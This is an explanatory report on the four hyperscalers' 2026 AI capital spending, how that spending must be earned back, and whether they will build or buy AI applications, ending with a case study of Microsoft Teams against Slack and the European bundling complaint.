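# Cloud companies' capital spending on AI and whether they will build or buy AI applications

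## Cloud companies, AI applications and the build-or-buy question

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta expect to spend about $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centres and chips for artificial intelligence. They are called hyperscalers because they run data centres at very large scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent theirs out as cloud services, while Meta builds mainly for itself. But other companies made several of the best-known AI applications, the products that users work with directly. These include OpenAI's chat assistant ChatGPT, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and the code editor Cursor, from the startup Anysphere. The build-or-buy question is whether the hyperscalers can build applications that catch up, and whether they will pay for other companies' applications if they cannot.

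### The layers of the AI business

An AI product has four layers. Chips and the data centres that house them form the bottom layer. Cloud companies rent out that computing power. Developers use it to train and run models, which generate text, code or images. An application lets people use a model through an interface and connects it to their files.

Nvidia and AMD dominate chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI dominate models, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). The cloud companies are trying to depend less on both groups. Google has used its own AI chip, the TPU, since 2015 and has the Gemini models. Amazon has Trainium chips and Nova models, and Microsoft has Maia chips and MAI models. Of the three, Google has got furthest with models. In Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a market study by a venture capital firm, Google had 21% of companies' spending on access to models,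 behind Anthropic at 40% and OpenAI at 27%.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures showing that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle came next at 4% each. Over the year, Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three. Synergy's ranking now also includes companies better known for AI models. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, has 3%, Anthropic 2% and OpenAI about 1%.

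Menlo Ventures estimated that companies spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025 and that startups received 63% of that money, up from 36% the year before.

A company can lead in cloud computing but trail in AI applications partly because different people buy them. A technology department signs a cloud contract after long negotiation, whereas a programmer can start using a coding tool right away. An established sales force is therefore less of an advantage in selling AI applications. Menlo Ventures found that 27% of spending on AI applications begins with individual users, compared with 7% for ordinary software, and that Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before it hired any enterprise salespeople.

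Cloud companies also earn money from applications that outcompete their own. S&P Global reports that Anthropic committed to train its Claude models on 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips and made similar pledges to Google and Microsoft. Amazon can therefore benefit from Claude Code without a popular coding tool of its own. Klein (2026) notes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that Amazon and Oracle have concentrated on selling capacity, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also use theirs to support their own AI labs.

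AI developers and cloud companies are moving into each other's businesses. Anthropic told investors, in the stock market listing filing that Klein quotes, that it is developing data centre infrastructure partly to depend less on cloud providers. For the cloud companies, moving up the stack secures supply and keeps margin that would otherwise go to outsiders. But S&P Global says it also brings the cost of research and specialist staff, and a greater risk that customers will be locked in to one supplier.

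### What would count as a product lag

Product lag here means the gap between a company's share of AI infrastructure and its share of users or revenue in AI applications. It is hard to measure because each kind of evidence has its own flaw.

Incumbents have more users. Okta makes software that manages employee logins, and its *Enterprise AI Index* (2026) draws on the company's records. In that data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each added more new business accounts than any established software company. But Anthropic, the largest of the three, still had less than half as many accounts as Microsoft 365 (the suite that includes Word and Excel) and less than a tenth of its monthly users. A person who opens Excel counts as a Microsoft 365 user whether or not they use its AI features, so the comparison is weak evidence of how popular Microsoft's AI is.

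Paying customers are a stricter test. Business software is usually counted in seats, each one user's paid subscription, but companies disclose seat numbers when it suits them. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, offers an outside proxy because it analyses the spending of more than 70,000 US businesses (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). In early 2026 Ramp reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 35.9% of those businesses paid OpenAI, 19.5% paid Anthropic and 4.5% paid Google. By October Anthropic had reached 44.8% and OpenAI 40.6%, according to Ramp's monthly update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

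The difference between Google's 4.5% and its 16% of the cloud market doesn't measure its lag, because the 4.5% is a share of firms and the 16% is a share of dollars. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* also warns that its data miss businesses that use Gemini at no extra charge inside Google Workspace, Google's office suite, so the 4.5% is an undercount.

Analysts do not agree on what to count as AI revenue. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found published estimates for the same year ranging from Menlo Ventures' $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion, about forty times as much. The ranking of the model makers also varies by source. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, puts Anthropic well ahead in companies' spending on models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of chief information officers by the venture firm a16z,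 gave OpenAI about 56% of their spending. The two firms asked different people about somewhat different purchases, so neither result refutes the other.

The most telling evidence is which product customers choose when they could have either. If a company already pays for an assistant from its office software supplier and its staff still ask for ChatGPT, price and access cannot explain the preference. Coding tools offer the cleanest comparison so far. Menlo Ventures points out that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, came first and had every structural advantage. Cursor still took a significant share, which Menlo attributes to shipping features such as multi-file editing sooner and letting programmers pick new models from any developer on the day of release.

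### Four routes into applications

A cloud company can get into AI applications by building a product, taking a stake in a company that has one, licensing the technology and hiring the people who developed it, or buying the company outright.

Building an application gives a cloud company the most control. The company keeps all the revenue from a first-party application (one that it makes and sells itself) and can add it to products customers already have, as Microsoft does with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google with Gemini. The company also bears all the risk that the application is mediocre.

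A minority stake, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI or those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic, gives a cloud company a share of the AI company's success and often a large cloud customer too. The cloud company does not get the product itself, and the AI company remains free to compete with its shareholder. These stakes make it harder to measure how far a cloud company lags in AI applications, because it may trail badly with its own applications and still profit from the successful ones.

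In a licence-and-hire deal, the larger company pays a startup for the right to use its technology and recruits its leaders, leaving the startup as a separate legal entity. Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. The buyer gets talent quickly but usually not the startup's users. Buying the startup outright brings its users, brand and staff, but takes the most cash. For large purchases, US law also requires the parties to notify the antitrust agencies before closing, which gives officials time to object. Licence-and-hire deals may not require this notice, which is part of their appeal.

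### Why incumbents trail and how they catch up

Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, examined why inventors so often lose out to imitators. His explanation depends on complementary assets, the other things a product needs in order to sell, such as distribution, manufacturing and support. In a later version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece opens with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. By contrast, the IBM PC contained nothing advanced for 1981, yet IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984.

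Teece's argument depends on how hard the invention is to copy and on timing. If patents or secrecy protect an invention, the inventor has time to assemble the complementary assets it lacks. Without that protection, rival designs compete at first, and complementary assets matter little. Once buyers settle on a dominant design, competition shifts to price and scale, and whoever controls distribution has the advantage. On this view, Cursor could lead early and Microsoft could still win later.

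Teece also distinguishes generic assets, which anyone can obtain on ordinary terms, from specialised ones. The data centres that this capital spending pays for are close to generic as long as Anthropic can rent capacity from three clouds at once, so owning them gives Amazon no special claim on the applications built on them. Integrations with a customer's email and documents are far more specialised. But even a generic asset can become a bottleneck when it is scarce, and S&P Global found that demand for AI capacity was exceeding supply.

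A different explanation concerns motive. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the invention cuts costs so far that even the new monopoly price would be below the old cost of production, the outsider can collect the whole monopoly profit from it. The monopolist gains only the difference between that profit and its old one. For example, if an office suite earns $100 and an AI product that makes it obsolete would earn $130, a newcomer would gain $130 by building the product and the owner of the suite would gain $30. For smaller inventions, the outsider earns the saving per unit multiplied by the output of a competitive industry. The monopolist gains less than the same saving multiplied by its own, smaller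 output, so the outsider still gains more.

Arrow's monopolist, however, is the only firm that can invent in its market. He treated a temporary monopoly that newcomers can enter as closer to competition, and the market for AI applications has many newcomers. If a rival is going to destroy the old profit anyway, the incumbent has a strong reason to build the replacement itself. Arrow's argument also cannot explain every lag. It might apply to Google's search advertising or Microsoft's office software, but Amazon has no comparable search engine or office suite to protect.

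Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, reached a related conclusion from the history of disk drive makers. Entrants start with products that an established firm's best customers do not want, improve them, and move upmarket. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* restates the dilemma as a risk of good management, in which managers who listen to customers and invest in what they ask for risk ignoring the rivals who will hurt them. The theory fits some AI products better than others. ChatGPT drew in millions of people who had never bought an assistant of any kind, which looks like a disruptive beginning. But Cursor went after professional programmers, whom GitHub Copilot was already serving, and Christensen's theory predicts that incumbents will win such contests.

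*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) makes the fullest case for the incumbents. A platform owner can enter a neighbouring market without a better product by bundling its own version with something the same users already have. RealNetworks had more than 90% of streaming media in 1998, but it rapidly lost share after Microsoft put Windows Media Player into Windows, even though the player was no major functional improvement over Real's software. The form of the bundle matters because a customer can ignore an optional extra but cannot avoid paying for a component that comes only as part of the whole.

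Envelopment does not always work, and when it does, it rarely displaces the target. Eisenmann and colleagues' working paper (2007, revised 2010) classifies 42 attempts. In four, the attacker largely or fully displaced its target. In 30, it established itself while the target kept its position, and in eight the entry failed or was going poorly. The cases were used to develop the theory and are not a representative sample, and some of the classifications now look dated. For example, the paper counts Blockbuster's move into DVD rental by post, against Netflix, as a success. In two of the failures, the attacker then bought the winner, as Google did with YouTube after Google Video lost to it and eBay did with PayPal after Billpoint lost to it.

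### Four forecasts

*SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026), by PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, comes close to the forecast that distribution wins. It argues that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are building computing capacity on which established software companies will deploy AI agents, and that infrastructure spending has come before applications in every earlier technology cycle. If so, applications lag now because infrastructure is built first. The Information, a technology news outlet, described how the distribution advantage might work. Google put Gemini into Workspace by default and raised the suite's price slightly, and Microsoft gave business users some Copilot features free, so a company might cancel its paid ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions. Ramp's figures so far are evidence against this, since Anthropic's share of paying businesses more than doubled in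 2026 with those bundles already on the market.

Kharazian, who runs the Ramp index, comes closest to backing the model labs. He expects SpaceXAI to join OpenAI and Anthropic in a three-way race for business customers. SpaceXAI's share of paying businesses rose 2.2 points in October to 6.3%, which he credits to a coding tool and a popular consumer agent, the same kinds of product that drove Anthropic's growth. But his data also give reasons for caution, since 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers, and average prices for model use fell 21% in a month. SpaceX is also on Klein's list of hyperscalers, so a win for SpaceXAI would be a win for a company that owns its data centres.

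Menlo Ventures argues that startups are winning and are likely to keep winning. It finds that their shares are highest in finance and operations software (91%) and sales software (78%), where it thinks the incumbents move too slowly or do not own the work that AI automates. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026) similarly argues that long-term success depends most on whether a company builds its product around AI or adds AI to an existing one. Menlo Ventures has invested in several of the startups it praises. Its application total also includes ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work, so some of the 63% share it credits to startups may belong to the labs, which would support Kharazian's forecast instead.

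The acquisitions of YouTube and PayPal are precedents for the forecast that cloud companies will buy what they fail to build, but the forecast has fewer committed backers. PitchBook's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Outlook* identifies companies likely to be acquired soon, but that doesn't mean Amazon or Google will buy them. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers to the cloud market will struggle to make a profit and that "there will be consolidation". He meant providers of computing, though these include OpenAI and Anthropic.

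Acquisitions have slowed recently, however. PitchBook's *Building, backing, and buying AI in 2026* (2026) counts 33 acquisitions by Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple in 2017 and only 12 so far in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only part of the year, so the comparison probably overstates the decline. In *AI Capital Spending Impacts*, Hanselman and Daly (2026) attribute the decline to spending on data centres, which they say leaves the hyperscalers little cash for acquisitions.

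## What the capital spending buys and how it has to be earned back

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The company pays up front, but its accountants deduct the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation. The company has to earn the money back over the life of the equipment, which it can do by renting out the capacity or selling products that run on it.

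### The record from 2024 to 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a similar 2024 figure of $241 billion for an unnamed group of hyperscalers, up from $154 billion in 2023 and rising to $416 billion in 2025.

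Amazon's spending on property and equipment, calculated as operating cash flow minus free cash flow, rose from $77.7 billion in 2024 to $128.3 billion in 2025. In the twelve months to September 2026, it was $210.7 billion (Amazon, 2026).

The table compares the latest quarter with the same quarter of 2025. Microsoft's 2025 figure comes from Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent advisory firm, and the other three are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates.

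| | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | January guidance for 2026 | October guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36bn | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Microsoft | $34.9bn | $45.2bn | $140bn+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Alphabet | $24bn | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $19bn | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $114bn | $210bn | $640bn+ | $720–740bn |

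The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, leaving over $200 billion of their planned spending for the fourth quarter. Alphabet alone would have to spend $63–73 billion that quarter to reach its target.

All four guidance figures cover calendar 2026. Microsoft's accounts run from July to June, so its first quarter of fiscal 2027 is the third quarter of 2026. The companies count leases differently. Accounting rules treat a finance lease much like buying the asset with borrowed money, and an operating lease as rent. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending only. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, puts Amazon's third-quarter spending at $75.9 billion, and Fitzgerald reaches $78.7 billion by adding finance leases. Alphabet also reports cash purchases. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases.

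Microsoft's capital spending figures include new finance leases in full but exclude operating leases. In July Microsoft (2026) lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases. It therefore set its 2026 guidance at about $175 billion, although it said its investment plans had not changed. In October it cut the figure to $170 billion because outside suppliers would deliver some capacity late.

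The capital spending totals exclude some construction. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its capex.

None of the four has given a figure for capital spending in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Microsoft has said only that its spending will grow in the fiscal year to June 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend $1 trillion in total, and the analysts' consensus on Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion, with no fall below that level before 2030. Alphabet has already committed to much of its share. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching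 past 2031, made up of $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations.

### Chips, buildings and depreciation

Amazon's total is the least specific to AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that the $220 billion includes robots and satellites. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, or about 65%. Alphabet says that the vast majority of its capital spending goes to technical infrastructure. About 65% of that is for servers and networking equipment with useful lives of six years, and 35% is for data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

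Microsoft's spending has moved towards equipment that wears out sooner. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up about half of its capex in the third quarter of 2025, two-thirds in the next quarter and three-quarters a year later, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). The new treatment of leases may explain part of the last increase, because it removes some buildings from the total. Higher prices for components, especially memory, explain another part, so capex has grown faster than the computing power it buys.

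Alphabet's split between equipment and data centres can be used to estimate annual depreciation. If it spends $200 billion, which is about its guidance for 2026, $130 billion goes to servers and networking equipment and $70 billion to data centres. Over six years, the equipment loses $21.7 billion of value a year. If the data centres last 20 years on average, they lose $3.5 billion a year. Depreciation on a single year's purchases is then about $25 billion a year. If newer chips make the old ones uneconomic after four years, the equipment loses $32.5 billion a year and the total rises to $36 billion.

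Depreciation leaves out electricity and the return that investors expect. Microsoft added nearly a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, when its capex was $37.5 billion. This comparison is rough, since companies often pay for capacity in a different quarter from the one in which it starts running, but it suggests that $200 billion buys about five gigawatts. Running five gigawatts all year at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $3 billion. For the return, we assume that investors want 10% a year on the money they have not yet recovered, and that revenue arrives in equal yearly amounts, like mortgage payments.

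| Yearly cost of $200bn of capex | Servers last six years | Servers last four years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $25bn | $36bn |
| 10% return on money not yet recovered | $13bn | $13bn |
| Electricity | $3bn | $3bn |
| Revenue needed | $41bn | $52bn |

At a 6% return, closer to what these companies pay on bonds, the first total falls to about $36 billion. Both totals leave out staff, maintenance and tax, so the revenue needed is higher. Chip life matters far more than the price of power. Shortening it by two years adds $11 billion a year, more than three times the whole electricity bill.

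Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, raised this risk on Microsoft's January earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). He pointed out that Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over six years, while its signed contracts run for an average of two and a half. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that three-year office software contracts pull the average down. She said customers had already contracted for many of the new GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, for most of their useful lives. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that Microsoft uses software to run the latest models on older chips.

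Hood's answer is good for chips that Microsoft rents out, provided the customers can pay. That depends heavily on OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the contracted backlog at the time. Her answer is weaker for chips that run Microsoft's own applications, because nobody subscribes to an assistant for six years, so Microsoft bears the risk that those chips go out of date.

So far cloud sales have grown fast enough to cover costs on this scale. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS sales rose 39% to $46.0 billion. Google Cloud's rose 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Together the three sold about $39 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. To earn back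 their combined 2026 capex of about $590 billion, they would need about $121 billion of revenue a year if servers last six years, and $154 billion if they last four.

This comparison is rough and could err in either direction. Some of the capex pays for warehouses and for the companies' own products, so cloud customers need not cover all of it. But cloud revenue also has to pay for staff and for data centres built in earlier years. If servers last only four years, there is almost nothing to spare, and higher capex in 2027 would require another year of growth at least as large.

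### Whom the scarce chips serve

Hood said in July that demand still exceeded supply. A company that is short of chips has to choose among renting them to cloud customers, running its own applications on them, and using them to develop models.

Renting out computing capacity is profitable. In the third quarter, AWS kept 39% of its sales as operating income and Google Cloud kept 36%. As long as every chip can find a renter, using one for its own assistant costs Microsoft the rent it could have charged, which is roughly what a startup would pay for the same chip. In that case, owning data centres gives a company's applications a secure supply of chips but little cost advantage. If capacity became plentiful, first-party applications could undercut rivals that still had to pay rent, because an idle chip costs its owner little more than electricity to run.

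In January, Hood described how Microsoft allocates its computing capacity. The company first meets growing use of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and of GitHub Copilot, then supplies research and product development, and gives the rest to Azure's outside customers. She said Azure's growth, reported at 39%, would have been "over 40" percent if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025.

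One more point of growth would have added only about $0.2 billion a quarter to Azure's revenue, which averaged roughly $18 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. But "over 40" is a minimum, and Hood did not say how much higher growth could have been. Her remark therefore shows the order in which Microsoft allocates chips, but not the share each use receives.

Nadella defended the policy on the same call, arguing that Copilot customers are worth having as well as Azure customers and that Microsoft should not maximise one business at the expense of the others. He had already told analysts in October 2025 that Microsoft was turning some business away and that its own research and models would set it apart in the long run, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, writes that the company has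 still struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models. Outside customers do gain when Microsoft uses its equipment better. In the third quarter of 2026, its engineers freed capacity across the fleet and sent it to Foundry, the service customers use to build their own AI software.

Amazon focuses most on outside customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as quickly. He described AWS as a long-term platform and rejected the idea that Amazon was renting out data centres for short-term gain. AWS's Bedrock service, for instance, offers models from many developers, and Jassy expects there to be six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years.

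Alphabet divides its capacity between Google's own products and cloud customers, and it has also begun selling systems built on its TPU chips. Meta has no comparable cloud business to spread the cost, so it has to recover its spending through advertising and new products such as Muse, an AI product that Meta says takes a lot of computing power to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements includes one with Meta, so Meta rents some capacity from a rival even while spending at least $135 billion in a year.

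### How application revenue divides

Company accounts do not show how much the incumbents earn from AI applications. Google Cloud's revenue mixes Workspace subscriptions with rented computing. In October 2026 Microsoft replaced its three reporting segments with two, one of which combines Azure with the Microsoft 365 subscriptions through which Microsoft sells Copilot. But Microsoft now reports Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars, so its cloud business is easier to measure than its applications.

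The most direct estimate of the split is still from Menlo Ventures, which gives startups 63% of a $19 billion market. That is about $12 billion, leaving about $7 billion for established firms. Menlo has an interest in a high figure for startups, because it gains if customers and other investors believe that the startups it backs are winning. Similarly, a16z has invested in OpenAI, which its own survey favoured.

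Ramp and Okta have less at stake than Menlo, and their data also support the claim that newer firms took much of the new business. But the data count customers, not revenue, so they don't confirm the 63% figure.

The size of the market matters more than the exact split. On the same assumptions as the table above, the $416 billion of capex in 2025 would need about $85 billion of revenue a year. The established firms' $7 billion is less than a tenth of that. Even if the hyperscalers had won every business application sale in that year's market, the $19 billion total would have covered less than a quarter of the revenue needed. Menlo counts only business customers, so its total leaves out consumer subscriptions and advertising.

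### Cash flow, borrowing and credit ratings

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came in the last quarter, as the total for the twelve months to June was still $150.6 billion.

Amazon accounts for the weakest part of that figure. Its free cash flow for the preceding twelve months fell from $38.2 billion at the end of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025 and minus $42.4 billion in September 2026, so the other three had about $105 billion between them. The decline came from Amazon's spending on property and equipment, which rose by $94.8 billion in the final year, while its operating cash flow grew 29% to $168.3 billion.

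Alphabet's capex equalled 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The company said that a European Commission fine and stocks of equipment for its TPU sales added to the shortfall. This was only Alphabet's second quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to *AI capex boom* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Meta's free cash flow was also slightly negative. Microsoft's was positive, and Hood said in July that she expected it to stay positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027.

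The companies are filling the gap with debt and new shares. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion through share sales and that Meta is considering $95 billion. *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle disclosed about $131 billion of new financing in one week around the end of October. The largest part was a credit facility of up to $80 billion that Amazon can use to buy equipment between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. Microsoft planned to sell $25 billion of bonds at interest rates of 4.85% to 6.35%.

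In July, analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's wrote that capex plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies (the four, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave). According to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, Moody's was worried that these companies are moving from software and services, which need few physical assets, to a business model that needs constant investment and outside money. Moody's put the direct debt of the six at about $460 billion.

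The danger varies by company. Moody's saw little threat for now to the investment-grade ratings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, but S&P Global cut Oracle's rating in June to one notch above junk. Smaller borrowers pay far higher interest than Microsoft. CoreWeave issued bonds at 9.67%, and ServerNews reports that their yield has since risen to 15%.

Shareholders reacted more sharply than the rating agencies. After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day, Amazon's 7% and Meta's 6%. Alphabet's search revenue had also grown more slowly than in the spring, so capital spending was not the only cause of its fall.

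### Whether the spending explains the product lag

One view is that a cloud company's capital spending is like a landlord's. A company that builds offices does not expect to run its tenants' businesses, and on this view the size of a cloud company's data centres is no guide to whether its applications will be good. Amazon fits this description best, and its latest list of AWS agreements includes OpenAI and Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. Growth in cloud sales can also cover most of the cost without any success in applications, which supports this view.

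The view of cloud companies as landlords renting out computing capacity only partly fits Microsoft and Alphabet, and it doesn't fit Meta. When chips are scarce, Microsoft gives its own assistants priority over its cloud customers. Meta's spending makes sense only if its own products and advertising earn the money back, so falling behind in AI applications would cost Meta far more than it would cost Amazon.

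The timing counts against the opposite explanation for how the lag began, that capex took the cash, chips and staff needed for better applications. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and hyperscaler capex barely changed between 2022 and 2023, according to Vanguard. Cursor had overtaken GitHub Copilot, the early leader, by the time the four companies' cash began to run short. They still had $209 billion of free cash flow in the year to September 2025, enough to pay for almost any application project they wanted.

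A chip shortage is no better an explanation, at least at Microsoft. Its Copilot assistants got priority for new capacity, yet Herrera says the business started slowly. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot then doubled from 15 million to 30 million between January and July 2026, while capex was rising quickly. If capital spending were taking resources away from Copilot, growth should have slowed.

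Capital spending may still crowd out other spending. Microsoft is under pressure to cut costs as it moves further into AI, and in October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, 27% of its workforce, though it expects fewer than 10% of them to accept. Cash for acquisitions is also scarcer, as Hanselman and Daly argue. But a company with a strong credit rating can borrow for a purchase or pay for it in shares. Microsoft lists both acquisitions and capital spending among the uses for its new $25 billion of bonds.

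## Microsoft Teams against Slack: an earlier case of extending a dominant product

In 2016 Microsoft could either buy Slack, a startup with a popular product for office workers, or build a rival, a choice much like the one it now faces in AI applications. It built Teams, included it in Office subscriptions, and passed Slack in daily users within about two and a half years. The contest is a recent example of what Eisenmann and colleagues call platform envelopment, and it is better documented than most.

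### From Slack's launch to its sale

Slack launched in 2014 and moved work conversations out of email and into channels, which are message streams for a single topic or team. Its early customers were mostly technology and media companies that used little Microsoft software, according to *The 800-pound gorilla*, an early employee's account published by Building Slack. Microsoft reportedly considered buying Slack for $8 billion before deciding to compete.

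On 2 November 2016 Microsoft announced Teams, which copied Slack's channels and connected them to the email, calendars and documents in Office 365, its online Office subscription. Slack replied the same day with a full-page newspaper advertisement, *Dear Microsoft*, arguing that craftsmanship mattered more than a list of features. Slack had about 4 million daily users at the time. *How Slack Versus Microsoft Could Play Out* (Lashinsky, 2016) reported that Office 365 had 85 million.

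Teams became generally available in March 2017. By July 2019 it had 13 million daily users, according to Sacra's *Bundles Drive Collaboration Dominance*, and Slack had 12 million that October. The newsletter Stratechery reports that Teams had 32 million in early March 2020 and 75 million in late April, after the pandemic had closed offices. Microsoft later reported 115 million. *Collaboration Tools and their Role in Agile Software Projects* (2025) gives a figure of 320 million, but this counts monthly users and is not comparable with the earlier daily figures.

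Mansfield, who advises companies on software contracts, wrote in 2020 that Slack had challenged Microsoft to show that it was not simply counting every firm that adopted Office 365 as Teams users. The early figures make such counting unlikely, because the 13 million daily users in 2019 were only 15% of the 85 million people who had Office 365 in 2016, and the subscription kept growing. The bundle also worked slowly at first, since most people who had Teams in 2019 did not open it on a given day.

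Slack's shareholders did well anyway. The company was worth about $19 billion when it listed its shares in June 2019, according to the payments firm Paddle. In late 2020 Salesforce, which sells customer management software and competes with Microsoft, agreed to buy it for $27.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *Butterfield had one hour with Benioff before Salesforce bought Slack*), 46% more than its value at listing.

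### Why the bundle worked

Office customers got Teams at no extra cost. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, called the choice "free" versus paid, because much of Slack's potential market already had an Office subscription. Microsoft could afford to give Teams away because each additional user adds almost nothing to its costs. Customers saved nothing by declining Teams, since Microsoft did not sell the same suites without it at the time.

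A company with Office 365 needed only one administrator to switch Teams on for the whole firm, and Microsoft's software updates often installed it automatically. Adopting Slack required a budget and, according to Rodgers's *Salesforce* (2026), the support of an entire executive team. Smaller firms tend to rely on outside technology suppliers, and Microsoft gave those suppliers a share of its subscription revenue, so they had a reason to recommend its products.

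Thompson compares the effect to Instagram Stories, which gave Instagram users less reason to try Snapchat. Teams could succeed by keeping Microsoft's customers from trying Slack, even if it didn't win over people who already liked Slack. *Building Slack* gives a similar account, in which Slack kept nearly all its customers and tripled its daily users to 12 million but lost much of its chance to reach companies that already paid for Office.

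Teams also worked with the log-in, contacts and files that staff already had. Thompson found Slack "massively better" at chat but still preferred Teams for organising his work, because everything was in one place. For firms like his, integration made Teams a better product, so bundling did more than hide the price.

Teams could therefore compete with Slack even if it was worse at chat, as long as Slack's advantage was worth less than Slack's price. Suppose a firm that already pays for Office values Slack at €14 per person per month and Teams at €10, and Slack costs €8. If Teams also cost €8, the firm would gain €6 per person a month from Slack and €2 from Teams, so it would choose Slack.

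If Teams comes with Office, the firm already has €10 of value at no extra charge. Slack would add €4 of value for €8, so the firm keeps Teams even though it prefers Slack, and saves €96,000 a year. Slack would have to cut its price below €4 to change the decision. But if the firm valued Slack at €20, it would pay €8 for the extra €10 of value, despite the bundle.

### The European complaint and the 2025 commitments

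Slack complained to the European Commission on 22 July 2020 that Microsoft was abusing its dominance in office software. Fortune (2020) compared the complaint with earlier European cases over the bundling of Windows Media Player and Internet Explorer. The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023, by which time Salesforce owned Slack.

In June 2024 the European Commission sent Microsoft its preliminary view that the company had tied Teams to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook since at least April 2019. Tying means making customers take one product in order to get another. Microsoft had begun selling suites without Teams in Europe in October 2023 and worldwide in 2024, but the Commission thought these changes were not enough. Microsoft disagrees with the objections but has offered commitments to settle the case, according to the Commission's *Meddelande från kommissionen som offentliggörs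 i enlighet med artikel 27.4* (2025), the Swedish version of an official notice.

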